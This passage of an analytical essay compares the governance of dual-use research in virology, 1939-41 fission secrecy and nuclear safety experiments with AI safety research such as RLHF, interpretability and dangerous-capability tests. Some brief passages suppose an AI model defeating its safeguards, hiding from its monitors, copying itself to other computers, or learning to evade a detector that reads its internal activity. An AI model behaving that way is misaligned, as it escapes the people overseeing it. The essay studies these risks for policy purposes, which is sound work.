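The policy would not prohibit any of the AI research in the earlier sections, because none of it involved a plan to make an organism. But rules for AI research could take a similar form, and at least one paper has tried to borrow from biology in this way. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) uses biologists' experience with dual-use research to decide which abilities evaluators should look for in AI models trained on biological data. It gives priority to abilities that could contribute to a large outbreak,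 and recommends testing for them before a model's release. Inglesby, one of the main critics of the ferret experiments, co-wrote the paper.

That approach keeps the pathogen as the source of danger and asks whether a model could help someone make it worse. To cover other AI risks, the model itself has to take the pathogen's place. "Worse harm" could then mean greater skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone build a weapon. Disrupting immunity could mean defeating a model's safeguards, and evading detection could mean hiding from the people who monitor it. Greater transmissibility could mean the ability to copy itself to other computers. This translation is only illustrative, but it is close enough to try on three projects:

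| Project | Does it seek, achieve or substantially risk a listed outcome? | Could it seriously harm society? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as used for InstructGPT | No, it made answers more helpful | Arguably, by speeding up AI | Allowed |
| The induction-heads study | No, it explained how existing models work | Arguably, by giving engineers ideas | Allowed |
| Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Yes, it sought greater ability in biology and hacking | Yes, if the tuned model had leaked and proved capable enough | Prohibited |

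The fine-tuning study is the clearest case. OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, so the study counts as research that "seeks" the first outcome, even though the result was barely better than existing models. A rule based only on results might have allowed the study, but OpenAI couldn't know the result without running the experiment. A lenient reviewer might classify the work as "potential" research instead, but that wouldn't help much, because the risk-reduction plan would have to remove the dangerous part of the experiment, which was its purpose.

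InstructGPT comes closest to falling under the list, though only on a technicality. It produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, which is arguably a worse harm, but rude text is not a significant consequence for society. No item on the list covers RLHF's larger effect on users and investment.

The induction-heads study would not need a review either. The second condition covers information hazards, but these matter only if the research also meets the first condition, and explaining how a model repeats a name does not. In March 2022, few experts would have seen a non-trivial chance of any dangerous outcome. Even the H3 architecture that followed only made language models cheaper to run. But the later work that trains models on signals from their own internal activity might need a review, because a model could learn to evade the detector that reads this activity.

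A definition like this suits virology because the harmful property is fairly easy to separate from what makes the research useful to everyone else. A more transmissible H5N1 is not a commercial product, so a ban on making one takes nothing off the market. In AI, dangerous abilities tend to come with general ones, as hazardous knowledge of biology did in the 2024 study of safety benchmarks. Training a more capable general-purpose model therefore carries a substantial risk of making it more dangerous, and a strict reading of the first condition would cover much of the industry's ordinary work.

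Even then, the rule would not cover RLHF, because RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam performance. To cover it, a regulator would have to add an eighth outcome, such as making a model more useful or more in demand. That outcome would also cover nearly every improvement a company makes to a product, including many that make it safer.

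## Secrecy over nuclear fission, 1939 to 1941

A government can stop a laboratory from making a virus by withholding its grant, but it can't take back a published measurement. In 1939, a few physicists saw that a new result about uranium might lead to a bomb, and they asked their colleagues not to publish it. Some AI safety researchers have looked to these physicists for guidance. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page case study of whether Leo Szilard, one of those who made the request, really had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the risk.

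### Why the extra neutrons mattered

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This process, called fission, releases a lot of energy for one atom, but far too little to be useful unless one split leads to others. That can happen only if fission also releases neutrons.

Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 1, it runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If k is 2, about 80 doublings are enough to split most of a kilogram of uranium, which takes around a millionth of a second in a bomb.

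Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, so k is always lower than the number released. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons but seldom splits. The rare uranium-235 splits easily, especially when slow neutrons hit it. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen.

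In early 1939, nuclear power seemed much closer than nuclear weapons. Nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and physicists thought a bomb made from natural uranium would need tons of the metal.

### Szilard's appeal and the French reply

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), reports that Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues correctly thought his proposed reaction unworkable, and they found the idea of secrecy alien to science.

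When Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939, he wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely outcome and Szilard by assuming it would happen.

Judging by the surviving letters between Szilard and Joliot, the first request to France for secrecy was tentative. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi two days after Szilard's did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team found the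 neutrons released by fission and published the result in March.

Two teams at Columbia had also found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard, who led one of them, later wrote that on the night of the discovery he had little doubt that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

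On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

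The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his team thought they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Later in April, Joliot wrote that he agreed with the principle but that any agreement had to include every laboratory able to do the work.

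That condition was easier to meet than he thought. Fermi and the French believed that physicists everywhere were looking for these neutrons, but Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing experiments of this kind. The French had also read a news report that a laboratory in Washington had found the neutrons, but it had seen only a few that appear seconds after fission, which are too rare to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. George Pegram, who had the final say at Columbia, decided to publish partly because he thought the results had leaked to Illinois, but the physicist there who knew about them had promised to keep quiet.

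In terms of the accounting formula, these physicists overestimated r_h, the replaceability of the hazard. Each laboratory was right that it couldn't keep the secret alone, but the two together might have kept it for a while. Fission was a German discovery, so German physicists would probably have found the neutrons eventually.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

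### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a new US government committee on uranium to address secrecy. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and the government left the censorship to them.

Szilard had already held back his own reactor calculations. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to delay his thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on uranium-238. Turner had predicted that a reactor would turn this common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

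On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him any papers on fission. His group would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. Authors whose papers were held back would eventually publish them with the original date and credit for having waited. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Within weeks Breit's group controlled what American physicists published on fission.

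Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) write in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that German scientists learned about the element now called plutonium from the Berkeley paper. A German army report of February 1942 praised the element as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters described no work on it. Germany had no cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, powerful enough to make samples for study. Its scientists also had nothing like the March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain who had worked out in a few days how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode.

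### The graphite measurements

The best-known result kept secret in 1940 was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether graphite can serve as a moderator. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target a nucleus presents to a neutron. Anderson and Fermi measured a cross-section of 3.0 millibarns (mb), low enough to make a graphite reactor look possible. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when Pegram asked.

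In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from the German company Siemens. They built a sphere 110 cm across and measured the diffusion length, L, which reflects how far neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. The absorption cross-section follows from it:

**σ_a = 1 / (3N²σ_sL²)**

N is the number of carbon atoms per unit volume, and σ_s is the scattering cross-section, which describes how readily carbon deflects neutrons. With L at 36 cm, the result was 9.2 mb. To see how much of this came from impurities, Bothe and Jensen burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 mb, so they attributed the other 7.5 mb to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that neutrons could not multiply in a carbon reactor if the figure reached 7.8 mb, and Bothe concluded that even very pure carbon was hardly usable.

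German researchers pursued heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), by Bruce Cameron Reed, described Bothe's result as an error with "profound consequences" for the German programme.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this account. Physicists on both sides used a scattering cross-section that was about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high. The table shows some of the wartime figures alongside modern ones:

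| Material | Wartime source | Wartime figure (mb) | Modern figure (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon | Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Siemens graphite | Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | Fermi and colleagues, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe was therefore roughly right about the graphite he had but wrong about carbon, because his graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million and boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. He assumed that any impurity that had survived Siemens's graphite furnace would also survive burning at a lower temperature and remain in the ash. But some of the boron escaped as gas, for reasons chemists worked out only in the 1950s.

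The Americans nearly made the same mistake. Fermi also burned some graphite in January 1941 and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but a physicist at another graphite company, which had analysed the material for him, thought any loss would be small. A month later Szilard still thought heavy water or beryllium more promising than graphite. Even the withheld figure of 3.0 mb was probably a lucky error, because commercial graphite should have absorbed more, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 mb.

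The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Graphite made from it gave a k of 0.995 in a May 1942 test. The government then prioritized the order for reactor graphite over all other war production, and Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction that December. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

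By then the Germans also knew about the boron, as Wilhelm Hanle had reported in April 1941 that it might explain Bothe's result. In its February 1942 review, the army accepted that pure carbon probably absorbed fewer neutrons than Bothe thought, but considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. Publishing the American figure in 1940 might have made German physicists look for boron sooner, but it would not have given them hundreds of tons of pure graphite. Park and colleagues therefore see the choice of heavy water as a reasonable response to shortages.

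In 1947, a former Siemens plant director complained to Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading reactor theorist, that nobody had asked the company for purer graphite. Park and colleagues think the director probably meant graphite purified in a hotter furnace, which removes other impurities but leaves the boron. Hanle, however, found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. A small batch might have settled the physics, though supplying a whole reactor that way would have been harder.

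Reed has since changed his view. His 2026 study with Popp and de Klerk calls Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", which goes too far, because Bothe's figure for pure carbon was more than twice the true one. The study adds that cost probably weighed heavily in the decision to use heavy water, since Germany didn't pay for heavy water from occupied Norway. It dates that decision to May 1940, but also says it rested on Bothe and Jensen's measurement, which came eight months later. Bothe was still recommending a carbon test reactor in June 1940, so the date Park and colleagues give, February 1942, fits the documents better.

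Keeping the carbon result secret may have misled allies as well as enemies. Some of the French team escaped to Britain in 1940. British researchers then adopted the French preference for heavy water and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

### Was this protective research?

The first experiments were mostly ordinary physics, though Szilard also wanted to know whether fission was dangerous. He told Joliot that he hoped to find too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Like a test of an AI model for dangerous abilities, the experiment could have shown that there was no danger. Instead it showed that there was one, and this result also gave other physicists a reason to pursue the chain reaction.

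The American bomb project had a clearer protective aim. In the summer of 1939, Szilard and Eugene Wigner first visited Albert Einstein about warning Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo. Such a warning might have slowed a German bomb without helping anyone build one. But they soon decided to approach the American government. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how Szilard drafted a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that warned about German research and urged an American effort to counter it.

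An American bomb could protect people from a German one only because it was just as dangerous. Unlike a vaccine, which protects people without being able to start a pandemic, the bomb could not have been made harmless and still protected anyone. Its benefit also depended on Germany trying to build a bomb.

Germany never began a project to build an atomic bomb, according to Popp and colleagues. They put the budget of its uranium research at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940. Nobody in America could be sure in 1941 that it hadn't, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time.

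Peierls later went through German physics journals from the first few years of the war and saw no sign of a large German project. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory designing the American bombs, described a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, though he warned that it might be a deception. By then, Popp and colleagues write, the American project had too much momentum to stop.

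Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the war with Japan continued. Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral questions raised by using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made every effort to keep the petition from reaching Truman. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, and after the war it kept building and testing new ones. The scientists who had joined the project to stop Hitler could not end it, even though its original benefit had disappeared and the hazard remained.

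### When withholding worked

The 1939 plan won support from other American laboratories and leading physicists in Britain, but it failed when Joliot's laboratory in Paris, one of only two places measuring fission neutrons, refused to join. The 1940 plan succeeded, though it also had to cover many laboratories. Shared aims mattered more than the number of groups. In 1939 Joliot was hoping to develop nuclear power, and Fermi thought a bomb unlikely. By June 1940 German troops were defeating France, and American physicists agreed that they wanted to keep the results from Germany.

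Physicists also gave up less under Breit's plan than by not publishing, because they kept their claim to have been first. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they still had reputations to make. The plan was easy to enforce because nearly all important American physics papers went through the editor of the *Physical Review*. AI safety groups with non-disclosure policies have no such checkpoint, and their rules cover only their own staff.

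Results that took more work to repeat did not always stay secret longer. Measuring absorption in carbon took a large amount of graphite, but German physicists made their own measurements. The calculations for the Frisch-Peierls memorandum took only a few days, yet nobody in Germany produced an equivalent analysis. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of such an analysis the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, because officials had no basis for funding one without it. If secrecy did keep Germany from a bomb, the memorandum is a stronger example than the graphite measurement. But the secret lasted partly by luck, since German physicists could have done the same calculation and apparently never tried.

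American physicists ran the censorship themselves while their country was still at peace, and they did not need state backing to do it. Building a bomb did require a state, because it took factories and a workforce that peaked at about 125,000 people. This made lapses in secrecy less harmful, since a published result was of limited use to a government that wasn't prepared to commit those resources. The Berkeley paper did little harm mainly because the German government never committed them.

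## Safety experiments on nuclear weapons

In 1940, physicists censored their own papers to keep the bomb from Germany. By the late 1950s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and its laboratories also had to make sure none exploded by accident. Some of their safety experiments released a little nuclear energy, and governments later argued over whether a nuclear test ban should allow them.

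### One-point safety

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a plane crash or a fire can set off. Early weapons used mechanical safeguards, such as keeping the nuclear material apart from the explosive, to prevent an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a short history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explain that the smaller weapons of the mid-1950s made this much harder and sometimes impossible. Designers therefore wanted even a fully assembled weapon to release no significant nuclear energy if its explosive went off. They called this one-point safety, because an accidental detonation might start at any single point in the explosive.

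Under the American standard, if the explosive detonates at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Four pounds is about an eight-millionth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The Department of Defense sets the criteria, and the Department of Energy applies them when it designs weapons.

The one-in-a-million probability applies only once an accident has happened, as the title of Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* says. The overall risk also depends on how often accidents happen. If the explosive went off in ten separate accidents, each involving a weapon that just met the standard, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion in at least one of them would be about 1 in 100,000. Weaver notes that there have been many accidents and close calls but no accidental nuclear detonation.

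In the 1950s, computers and physical models were too crude to show whether a design was safe, so the laboratories had to test the design itself. Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* gives a yield of 55 tons for Pascal-A, a 1957 safety test, which is about 30,000 times the four-pound limit.

### The experiments of 1960 and 1961

The United States suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union soon joined the moratorium. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend heavily on where the detonation began, so a design that had passed one test might still be unsafe. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military halted some production and severely restricted how the weapons could be handled. Redesigning them seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out,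 and mechanical safety devices were not feasible in some important cases.

In August 1959, Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments as a way around this. These experiments combine high explosive with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense. Each series would start at a level where no nuclear reaction could occur, then move up in small steps and stop below an agreed energy limit.

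Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wanted President Eisenhower to understand exactly what he was approving. Bradbury wrote that his staff "must be confident that what they are being asked to do is honest". The Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. He approved the experiments, and the message to Los Alamos said that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The government did not announce the work but planned to have a statement ready in case it needed one.

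Los Alamos ran 35 of these experiments from January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory ran fewer in Nevada. In the first few months, the largest nuclear energy release was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. The largest in the Los Alamos programme, in June 1961, was equivalent to 0.4 pounds. The experiments ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing that September.

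The results confirmed that some weapons needed changes. For one of them, Los Alamos happened to have a safer version that had passed a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so it could modify the weapons already in service. For another, not yet in production, the experiments showed how to make the design safe but not how powerful the safe design would be. That weapon was delayed until well after testing resumed.

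In 1966 a B-52 bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain. High explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the modification cut the risk of a significant nuclear yield in such an accident by a factor of more than 1,000. If the modified weapon only just met the one-in-a-million standard, the old one would have had a more than 1 in 1,000 chance of such a yield. Outsiders can't check the estimate because the details are secret, but even a much smaller improvement would have been a large benefit from experiments that released so little energy.

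The experiments also had some military value. Thorn and Westervelt say they could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of the newer type of weapon. But Los Alamos also used the technique to collect data on nuclear materials, and the work kept some designers and test specialists in practice, which proved essential when full-scale testing resumed. The laboratory saw this as a benefit, though anyone who hoped to make the moratorium permanent would have disagreed.

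### Are safer weapons easier to deploy?

Safety research might also add to the danger by removing obstacles to deploying weapons, much as RLHF helped make language models good enough for a mass market. The events of 1959 partly support this. Production and handling became harder as soon as the military doubted that its weapons were safe, and one new weapon entered service late because nobody had tested a safe version.

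But safety does not seem to have driven demand for the weapons. The military wanted smaller weapons for its new bombers and missiles, and four systems entered service before their designers had fully established whether they were safe. Some of the later safety work modified weapons already in the stockpile. The United States stopped producing nuclear weapons in 1991, and its laboratories have continued to study the safety of the old ones. Thorn and Westervelt give no figures for how many extra weapons, if any, the military deployed because of the experiments.

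Even if safer weapons led to wider deployment, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion could fall. If the Palomares estimate is right, accidents like that one would have had to become more than a thousand times as common to cancel the benefit of the modification. But this calculation leaves out deliberate use in war, which one-point safety does not prevent and which is the greater danger from having more weapons in more places.

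Use-control locks prevent someone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. A lock doesn't increase a weapon's yield, and engineers can develop one without a nuclear experiment, so they learn little or nothing from the work about making a more powerful bomb.

Locks could still make a government that worries about theft or a rogue officer more willing to station weapons abroad. The Department of Defense treats safety, security, survivability and use control as interrelated, and its guidance forbids decisions about one that ignore the effect on the others. But that guidance isn't evidence that locks increased the number of weapons abroad, and the NATO weapons were already there when Kennedy gave his order.

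### Asking for a safety exemption

Safety experiments became an issue again when countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. By then the United States had stopped testing again, after more than 1,000 tests. Britain and France wanted the treaty to let them test in "exceptional circumstances". According to *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations for UNIDIR, British officials mainly talked about making designs safer, while France seemed more interested in whether its weapons would work.

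All the countries without nuclear weapons opposed a written exemption for safety tests. India and Pakistan argued, in effect, that a country with an unsafe weapon should get rid of it. China, Russia and the United States also opposed the exemption, apparently because nobody could verify that a safety test was not helping to improve a weapon. UNIDIR reports one theory that British officials had already decided to do without the tests, and kept asking for them as a bargaining chip or to help France. Britain dropped the demand on 6 April 1995, as the government later confirmed (Hansard, 1995).

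The United States wanted a smaller exemption of its own. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reports that the Clinton administration had defined "zero" as any yield up to four pounds, the limit in its safety standard. According to The Independent, the Pentagon asked for much larger tests, of up to 500 tonnes, to make sure that the weapons remained safe.

Cochran and Paine (1995), of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, were among the most influential critics of hydronuclear experiments. In passages quoted by UNIDIR, they argued that the experiments "indisputably constitute nuclear weapon test explosions" and that their safety benefit was small compared with the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. They also warned that tests of 100 to 200 tons could partly check the performance of new designs.

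That warning does not contradict Thorn and Westervelt's claim that hydronuclear experiments were almost useless for designing new weapons. The two pairs of authors were describing very different yields:

| Yield, as an amount of TNT | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.4 pounds | The largest Los Alamos hydronuclear experiment |
| 4 pounds | The limit in the one-point safety standard, and Clinton's first definition of "zero" |
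| 100 pounds | The limit the Carter administration chose for a test ban in the 1970s |
| 100–200 tons | Tests that Cochran and Paine said could help check new designs |
| 500 tons | The Pentagon's proposal in 1995 |

A 500-ton test would release about 250,000 times as much energy as a four-pound experiment, so a good argument for the experiment does little to justify the test. A test that shows whether a repaired weapon will work can also help show whether a new design will.

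### What the JASON scientists found

In 1995 the Department of Energy asked JASON, a group of scientists from universities and the weapons laboratories who advise the US government, whether small tests were still useful. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded that the weapons due to remain in service were safe and reliable. Hydronuclear experiments could at best confirm one-point safety, and the American arsenal had no present or expected need for such confirmation. The experiments were also poor at detecting small changes in performance, because the experimenters had to alter the weapon so much.

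Tests of up to 500 tons could add some confidence in repaired or remanufactured weapons, but only if the laboratories kept testing for as long as the weapons remained in service. Drell and colleagues pointed out that continued testing would turn a complete ban into a limit on yield. If a serious fault appeared, even 500 tons might not be enough. Certifying the repair could require tests of more than about 10,000 tons, and the United States would have to withdraw from the treaty under its standard withdrawal clause to conduct them.

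JASON's conclusions don't show that the earlier experiments were unnecessary. In 1959 Los Alamos had no reliable way to calculate one-point safety. By 1995 it had much better computers and the results of past tests to check its calculations against. Drell and colleagues thought these results could support calculations for any new accident scenario. The laboratories could get most of the safety benefit without another nuclear release partly because they had already run so many tests.

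Thorn and Westervelt took the old safety problems as a warning that a country relying on nuclear weapons could get into "serious trouble" when it stopped testing. Drell and colleagues, writing for JASON, thought that the past problems that needed nuclear tests had come mainly from incomplete or inadequate design work, and were convinced that the laboratories had corrected those problems. Both accounts fit the events of 1959, because the testing moratorium made the safety problem harder to solve but did not cause it.

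### How the limit became zero

President Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban on nuclear tests (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1995). France had accepted the same principle a day earlier.

JASON's findings made this decision easier to defend, but politics also mattered. In July 1994 many negotiators had been willing to accept hydronuclear experiments if that would produce a test-ban treaty before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next spring. They missed that date, and the conference made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in May 1995. China tested a nuclear weapon within days, and in June France announced it would resume testing. Many of the countries that had just given up nuclear weapons for good felt betrayed, and they became much less willing to grant the nuclear powers an exception. Consumers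 in several countries boycotted French goods, and American campaigners sent the White House more than 35,000 letters and messages calling for a complete ban on testing.

An exemption would also have made cheating harder to identify, because preparations for a hydronuclear experiment at a test site could look much like preparations for a larger test. But Clinton admitted in the White House (1995) transcript that existing monitors could not reliably detect very small tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that other countries could therefore cheat under a zero limit while the United States kept its word. The same objection applies to a four-pound limit, since monitors that miss a very small explosion can't measure whether it stayed under the limit.

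The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't mention zero yield or define an explosion. India had proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material, but other delegations disliked the proposal's wording. The zero-yield limit therefore depends on how governments say they understand the text. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

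### Testing without a nuclear explosion

Clinton attached conditions to his support for the ban, including steady funding for a programme called stockpile stewardship. Its scientists use computer simulations, laboratory experiments and old test results to check that weapons remain safe and will still work. They also run subcritical experiments, which subject nuclear material to high explosive without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction (k stays below 1).

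*Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020) compares the method to designing a suspension bridge. Engineers can't test every bridge until it collapses, so they estimate the worst load it might face and the load at which it would fail. They then make the gap between the two larger than the uncertainty in both estimates. Weapons scientists look for a similar gap between the worst conditions a weapon might face and the point at which it would stop working.

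Péczeli and Goodwin say this approach has sometimes revealed more than nuclear testing did. After one weapon failed a test, its designers increased the power of part of it until it passed, without learning why it had failed. Years later, scientists used the stewardship programme's tools to find and fix the cause. Goodwin used to run Livermore's nuclear weapons programme, so he is not a neutral source, but a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study also found that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests. A minority disagree, including John Hopkins and David Sharp, two retired Los Alamos scientists who argued in 2018 that the scientific basis for judging the weapons was eroding.

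Stewardship also helps preserve the ability to make new weapons. Péczeli and Goodwin write that its skills and technologies are "closely aligned" with those needed for weapon development. In the 2000s, American officials were confident that earlier test results would let them introduce a new warhead without further testing, though Congress ended the project's funding. Stewardship is less helpful for a design unrelated to anything the laboratories have tested, which would be harder to certify.

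Disarmament supporters object to using simulations and laboratory experiments in place of nuclear tests. The Western States Legal Foundation argued in the 1990s that experiments meant to supply the design information once gained from tests violated the spirit of a test ban. Christopher Evans, writing on the law of nuclear testing, says that allowing simulations and subcritical experiments undermines the test ban treaty's contribution to disarmament. Indonesia tried to have the treaty ban both, but the nuclear powers refused.

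Whether stewardship adds to the danger depends on what the United States would have done without it. The programme preserved a large hazard if the country would otherwise have let its weapons and expertise decline. But if it would have kept testing, stewardship probably reduced the hazard, because testing would have preserved the same expertise and given designers more freedom to try new ideas. Continued testing seems the more likely alternative for the 1990s, since Clinton used the programme to win support for the test ban from the laboratories, the Pentagon and Congress.

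### The dispute over new tests, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear weapons testing. His officials have mainly defended the order by pointing to rivals rather than safety. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian news report based on AFP reporting, describes a February speech by Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official. Yeaw said the United States would test on an equal basis with China and Russia, but that this did not mean returning to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He also said data from June 2020 pointed to a small underground nuclear explosion in China.

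China denies the accusation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no convincing evidence of a nuclear explosion, and the head of the organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Neither finding rules out a very small test, which might escape detection.

In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, another State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. According to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), a Reuters report, he did not rule out underground nuclear explosions and said that not testing while Russia and China did put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

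Resuming full tests could make that disadvantage worse. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expected other countries to respond with their own tests and use them to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Parney Albright, a former Livermore director, had similarly told Péczeli and Goodwin in 2020 that rival countries had more to learn from new explosions because they had invested less in stewardship.

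On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. The agency said the aim was to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country hides a nuclear explosion by muffling its shock waves (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better detection would help settle disputes like the one over China and make a zero limit easier to enforce.

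## What the cases share and where alignment differs

The table compares the cases on the five questions. As before, r_h is the replaceability of the hazard. The American rules on gain-of-function research appear only in the last column because they are a way of containing research.

| Case | Meant to protect against | Route of the hazard | Size of the hazard, and r_h | A safer way to the benefit? | What could contain it |
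|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | AI that pursues a badly specified goal | A product more people wanted | Powerful AI sooner by a few days to eight weeks or more; r_h disputed | Waiting for others to build it | Little, once the method was public |
| Interpretability | Faults hidden inside a model | Reuse by engineers | Cheaper models, no known gain at the frontier; r_h probably high | Narrower studies, which may miss surprises | Showing risky results to a few people first |
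| Study of safety benchmarks | Capability gains passed off as safety | None apparent | Close to zero | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Release of a model with unknown dangers | The test itself | Small until the break-ins of 2026; r_h low for those | Simulated targets, with less informative results | Isolation and live monitoring |
| Ferret experiments | A flu pandemic | The experiment, then reuse of its methods | Estimates of accident risk differ about 2-billion-fold; r_h high for the knowledge, low for accidents | For most health benefits, but perhaps not for the proof | Secure laboratories; since 2026, a ban on federal funding |
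| Fission research | A German bomb | Reused knowledge | Helped start official programmes; r_h lower than the physicists assumed | Delayed publication that preserved credit | Journal editors; the size of the factories a bomb needs |
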